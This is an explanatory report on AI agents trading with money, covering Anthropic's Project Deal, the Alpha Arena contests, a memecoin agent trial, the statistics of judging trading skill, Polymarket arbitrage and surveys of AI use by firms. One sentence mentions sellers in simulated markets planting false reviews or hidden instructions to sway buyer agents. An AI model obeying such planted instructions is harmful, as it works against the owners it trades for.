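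In the best-known commercial version, Amazon began selling spare data center capacity as "spot instances" in 2009. Customers named the highest price they would pay and lost the machine if the market price rose above it. In 2017 Amazon stopped requiring bids and made prices change more gradually, presenting the new system as simpler and less prone to interruptions.

Interruptions do more harm in computing than in air conditioning. A thermostat that loses a five-minute auction lets the room warm by a fraction of a degree. A program that needs ten hours and loses its machine after nine may have to start again, wasting those nine hours. Customers could protect themselves by bidding very high, but if many do so, the bids no longer show who needs the machines most. They could also save a program's progress regularly, which takes extra effort and machine time.

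It isn't clear how much customers' bids ever determined Amazon's spot prices. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues at the Technion in Israel studied the early prices and concluded that, most of the time, an algorithm probably picked them at random within a narrow range, rather than basing them on bids. If so, any gain from using idle machines came from Amazon's low prices and not from the bidding, and Amazon could drop the bidding without losing that gain.

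## Real-money trials of AI agents and surveys of their use

For one week in December 2025, language models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic for real money. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Other trials, in which agents bet real money on cryptocurrencies and share prices, have had much worse results.

### A week of trading between colleagues

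In the market described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each participant spent less than ten minutes telling the model Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. Participants later received the $100 as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

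The agents traded in a channel on the company's Slack messaging system. Software picked agents at random, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal without asking its owner. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real, and participants didn't find out which until they had rated their results in all four.

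People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each than people with a Haiku agent. Anthropic compared 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the trial and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

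These price differences only move money between buyers and sellers. The two extra deals could be new value, or Opus agents could have won them from Haiku agents that wanted the same items. The four versions produced 782 deals in total, with 186 in the real one and an average of 199 in the other three. These counts give no sign that a market of only stronger agents produces more trade, but four markets are too few to tell.

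Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation, so a test this small could easily miss a real preference. People may also care less about a few dollars than about whether their agent found the things they wanted.

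Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

Conditions in this market were unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, and they had to hand over the goods to colleagues they would see again. The stakes were small, and participants had little reason to plant false reviews or hidden instructions, as some sellers did in the simulated service markets. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service, but people who volunteer for an AI experiment are probably keener on the idea than others.

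The trial also had no comparison group of employees who traded for themselves. An ordinary message board might have led to much the same deals, though it would have taken more of people's time. The agents also made some odd choices, such as buying one owner the same snowboard he already had. A better test would randomly assign some people to trade for themselves and compare the total surplus in the two groups. The interviews already covered most of the prices needed to calculate it.

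### Contests in which models bet on prices

When an agent bets on a price for a few hours, its gains come mostly from another trader's losses, and both pay fees. The best-known test of such agents is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 runs. For 17 days in October and November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid.

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every model got the same instructions, prices and account figures every two or three minutes, but no news. Each model could buy, sell, hold or close a position in six cryptocurrencies. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and allow leverage, meaning positions worth more than the money in the account.

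Leverage turned a 2.75 percent rise in the price of bitcoin into an 18 percent gain on Claude Sonnet 4.5's account. With $10,259 in the account, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. The price reached the model's target of $111,000 within 16 hours, and the trade made about $1,840. Just before the trade closed, the account was up 23 percent since the start of the contest.

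Two weeks later, most of the accounts, including Claude's, had shrunk badly. The published final figures match for the two winners but differ for the losers. The table compares the returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) with those implied by the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Return, Sina | Return, ForkLog |
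|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |
| All six together | −28% | −30% |

Fees probably explain part of the losses. In Nof1's trial runs before the contest, agents kept taking gains that were smaller than the cost of trading. If an exchange charges 0.05 percent on each purchase and each sale, buying and selling a $50,000 position costs $50, and a hundred such round trips use up half of a $10,000 account. Gemini made 238 trades in the contest and Qwen only 43. Sina points out that the contest had no account that simply held bitcoin, so the results can't show whether even Qwen beat the market.

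From late November, eight models traded tokens linked to US technology shares for two weeks in four contests, with $10,000 per model in each. One contest imposed a defensive style, one encouraged high leverage, and one showed the models how their rivals were doing. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only 6 of the 32 accounts finished in profit. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12 percent across the four contests. It gained 35 percent in the contest where it could see how its rivals were doing, so it averaged less than 5 percent in the other three. In the contest that Grok won, it made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

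Results look similar in other contests. The blog Flat Circle compared 11 of them, according to ThinkAdvisor. At least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded mainly currencies at live prices. After six weeks, returns ranged from a gain of 9.9 percent for Qwen to a loss of 15.1 percent for DeepSeek. An earlier version of DeepSeek had come second in the first Alpha Arena. Nof1 had not started its second full season by late November 2026.

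### Thousands of agents with their owners' money

In the largest trial, 3,505 customers funded accounts with their own money, and copies of one Qwen model traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually have no business behind them, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report the trial, which their own research group ran, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

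The median account ended with 49 percent of its starting value, and 16 percent of accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so a coin had to rise by almost 5 percent for an agent to break even on buying and selling it. Fees came to roughly $460,000 on about $20 million of trading. Owners withdrew 92 percent of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so the group as a whole lost much less than the median account, possibly because a few accounts gained a lot or because people with larger deposits lost less.

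The agents also tended to trade together. In a single hour on March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 waves of selling in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, and the accounts' holdings became more alike over time. Models by Kohli and by Meng and Chen predict this kind of herding in share markets. But these agents all used the same model and could choose from only twelve coins, so they had much less room to differ than share investors do.

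The group's next platform lets people design their own agents, most of which trade simulated money at live prices. Over one week in August 2026, 15 percent of the agents made a profit, compared with 53 percent of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so these traders may have been better than average. But the simulated trades left out some real costs, which made the agents' results look better.

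Leverage caused much of the money lost. Agents typically bet five times their stake in both calm and volatile markets, and the owner's risk setting strongly influenced this multiple. The exchange forced a sale in 3.2 percent of positions because the loss had grown too large, and these positions accounted for 74 percent of all the money lost on losing trades. A fixed rule of selling after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percent per position, but not enough to make a profit.

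A stronger model didn't help either. Barton and colleagues gave three leading models the same 416 situations from the platform and found no measurable difference in decision quality, although one model cost about 25 times as much to run as another. In Project Deal, by contrast, the better model clearly got better results. A negotiator can learn something from the other side's messages, whereas public prices probably help little in predicting a coin's price an hour later.

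### Why a few weeks say little about skill

If a cryptocurrency rises or falls by about 3 percent on a typical day, an agent without any skill that bets five times its account gains or loses about 15 percent a day. Because good and bad days partly cancel out, the typical move over 17 days is about √17 times as large, or 62 percent. Chance alone could therefore explain almost any return in the Alpha Arena table.

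Contests with many entrants also produce lucky winners. If 32 unskilled agents each had an independent 5 percent chance of an impressive result, the chance that at least one got it would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81 percent. Repeated losses are better evidence than a single win, because fees reduce every agent's returns, lucky or not.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six small and medium-sized models on three past periods of the US stock market, without real money. Once a week, each agent chose among 56 large companies. Wang divided the returns into the part that came from general exposure, such as to the whole market or fast-growing companies, and the rest, called alpha. Only alpha could be a sign of skill in picking shares.

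Even with a year of daily returns, the estimate of alpha, the return not explained by an agent's exposures, typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. An agent would need an estimated alpha of about 14 points in a year before chance became an unlikely explanation. The error shrinks with the square root of time, so an agent with a true alpha of 5 points a year would need (14.4/5)², or about eight years, to reach the same threshold. An agent with a true alpha of 10 points would need about two years.

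Researchers can also repeat a test in a replay, but not in a live market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a single run could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Wang found no significant alpha in any of the 91 runs, and alpha averaged −2.3 points a year. In 2026, up to November 11, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 percent, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 12.1 percent. In the falling market of 2022, all six models lost less than the fund. Both results occurred because the agents kept about half their money in cash. Stronger models might do better, but the replay didn't include them.

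Replays of past markets can mislead because the models may remember what happened. Wang asked one model how individual shares had moved over short periods in 2022, without giving it any data, and it got the direction right 75 percent of the time. Replays can also show an agent news before it was published. A simple rule for trading on headlines gained 0.32 percent per trade when the data paired evening news with the same day's closing price, but lost 0.07 percent per trade when news appeared only after publication.

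The replay of 2020 is relevant to Kohli's dispute with Meng and Chen. The agents had 69 percent of their money in shares at the market's peak on February 19, 14 percent at its low on March 23, and only 42 percent by the end of June. They moved money out of shares altogether, whereas Kohli's agents usually just switch between companies. Shared opinions could therefore do more harm than Kohli's simulation suggests, unless real agents have a fixed target for how much they hold in shares.

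*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system's simulated account gained 34.5 percent between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while the S&P 500 fund gained 14.4 percent. But the account ran on the system's fixed fallback rules and fell further from its peak than the fund did. It also bought shares that had recently risen, and a simple trend-following rule in Wang's tests beat the fund in 2026 too, so the gain may have come from that style of investing.

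### Arbitrage in prediction markets

Some automated trading profits don't depend on forecasting skill or luck. Polymarket is a website where people trade shares in the outcomes of elections, sports matches and other events. A "yes" share pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and their shares cost $0.40, $0.35 and $0.20. Buying one of each costs $0.95 and pays $1 whoever wins, for a certain profit of $0.05. In general, the profit on a full set is 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), where each p is the price of one outcome. This is a form of arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices.

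The trade has two practical difficulties. The orders don't all go through at the same moment, and if the third share rises to $0.27 before the program buys it, the set costs $1.02. The money is also tied up until the event is over. Polymarket partly solves the second difficulty with a converter for "no" shares, which pay $1 if an outcome doesn't happen. A "no" on each of the first two candidates always pays the same as $1 plus a "yes" on the third, and the converter immediately exchanges the two "no" shares for the dollar and the "yes". Someone who buys the two "no" shares for $1.21 and can sell the "yes" for $0.23 earns two cents within seconds.

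Estimates of what traders have earned this way differ by a factor of more than 100. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates a total of $39.6 million for events that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found $291,424 for the same period.

The larger figure combines purchases that an account made within about an hour. Suppose someone buys "yes" at $0.40 and, half an hour later, after some news, buys "no" on the same outcome at $0.50. That counts as ten cents of arbitrage, but until the second purchase it was an ordinary bet that could have lost money. Gebele and colleagues count a conversion only if the trader acquired the shares in the ten seconds or so before it, and a full set only if the trader completed it within ten minutes. They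 also leave out "yes" and "no" purchases on a single outcome, because Polymarket matches both in what is effectively one order book. Their method misses slower arbitrage, but its total is probably closer to what traders earned without taking risks.

Counting the same opportunity repeatedly can also inflate the total. If an offer with $5 of profit stands for a minute and a program records prices every second, adding up the records gives $300. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) therefore counts only the largest profit available while each opportunity lasts.

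A few accounts earned much of the money. In Saguillo and colleagues' data, the top ten made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total. The top account made $2.01 million in 4,049 transactions, which suggests that a program, not a person, was trading. By the stricter count, ten addresses earned about three-quarters of the profit from conversions. Competition seems to be increasing. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to $0.20 in 2025 and $0.08 in early 2026, though changes in the market may explain part of the decline.

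This trading corrects prices in the sense that buying the three candidates' shares pushes their prices up until they add up to $1. In hours sampled in April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of profitable mispricing in the direction the converter doesn't handle, and only 36 in the direction it does. This fits the idea that easier arbitrage keeps prices consistent, but they couldn't show that arbitrage trades closed the gaps.

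Prices that add up to $1 can still be wrong. Prices of $0.42, $0.37 and $0.21 are as misleading as before if the first candidate really has a 60 percent chance. Stiglitz's objection to high-frequency trading applies here too, so most of the profit is a transfer from people who sold too cheaply. Competition returns part of the profit to these sellers by pushing prices up sooner, but it can also lead traders to spend money on faster programs, as on stock exchanges.

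Language-model agents could help by comparing the wording of different questions, which simple programs can't do. Saguillo and colleagues used a model to look for linked markets about the 2024 US election. After automatic checks, 374 pairs remained, but only 13 were suitable for arbitrage. Traders had made about $95,000 from these pairs.

### How firms use AI

Contests and trials don't show how common AI trading agents are. ThinkAdvisor reported that banks and funds use language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, but that people still generally make the decisions when real money is at stake. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told it in May 2026 that giving a model money and letting it trade alone is "not a thing yet". Thousands of people had already done so with memecoins by then, and Coinbase and Robinhood began offering agents to their customers shortly afterwards.

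The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2024. Three-quarters of the firms that responded already used AI. About 55 percent of the uses involved at least some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The survey covered insurance, lending and other services as well as trading. It came before the consumer trading agents of 2026, so it serves only as a baseline for measuring how far autonomous AI has spread since.

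Percentages like these measure the number of uses rather than the money involved, so a chatbot that answers staff questions counts the same as a program that trades millions of pounds a day. The difference between a support tool and an autonomous agent also matters less for some risks than it seems to. If a hundred fund managers ask the same model which shares to sell and then approve its answer, the sales will still happen at the same time, even though a person made each decision.

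Agents also vary in how autonomous they are. In the trials by Barton and colleagues, agents placed orders without approval, but their owners chose settings for risk, trade size and frequency. A useful survey would cover what firms' agents may do without approval, how much money they control, and which company supplies the model.
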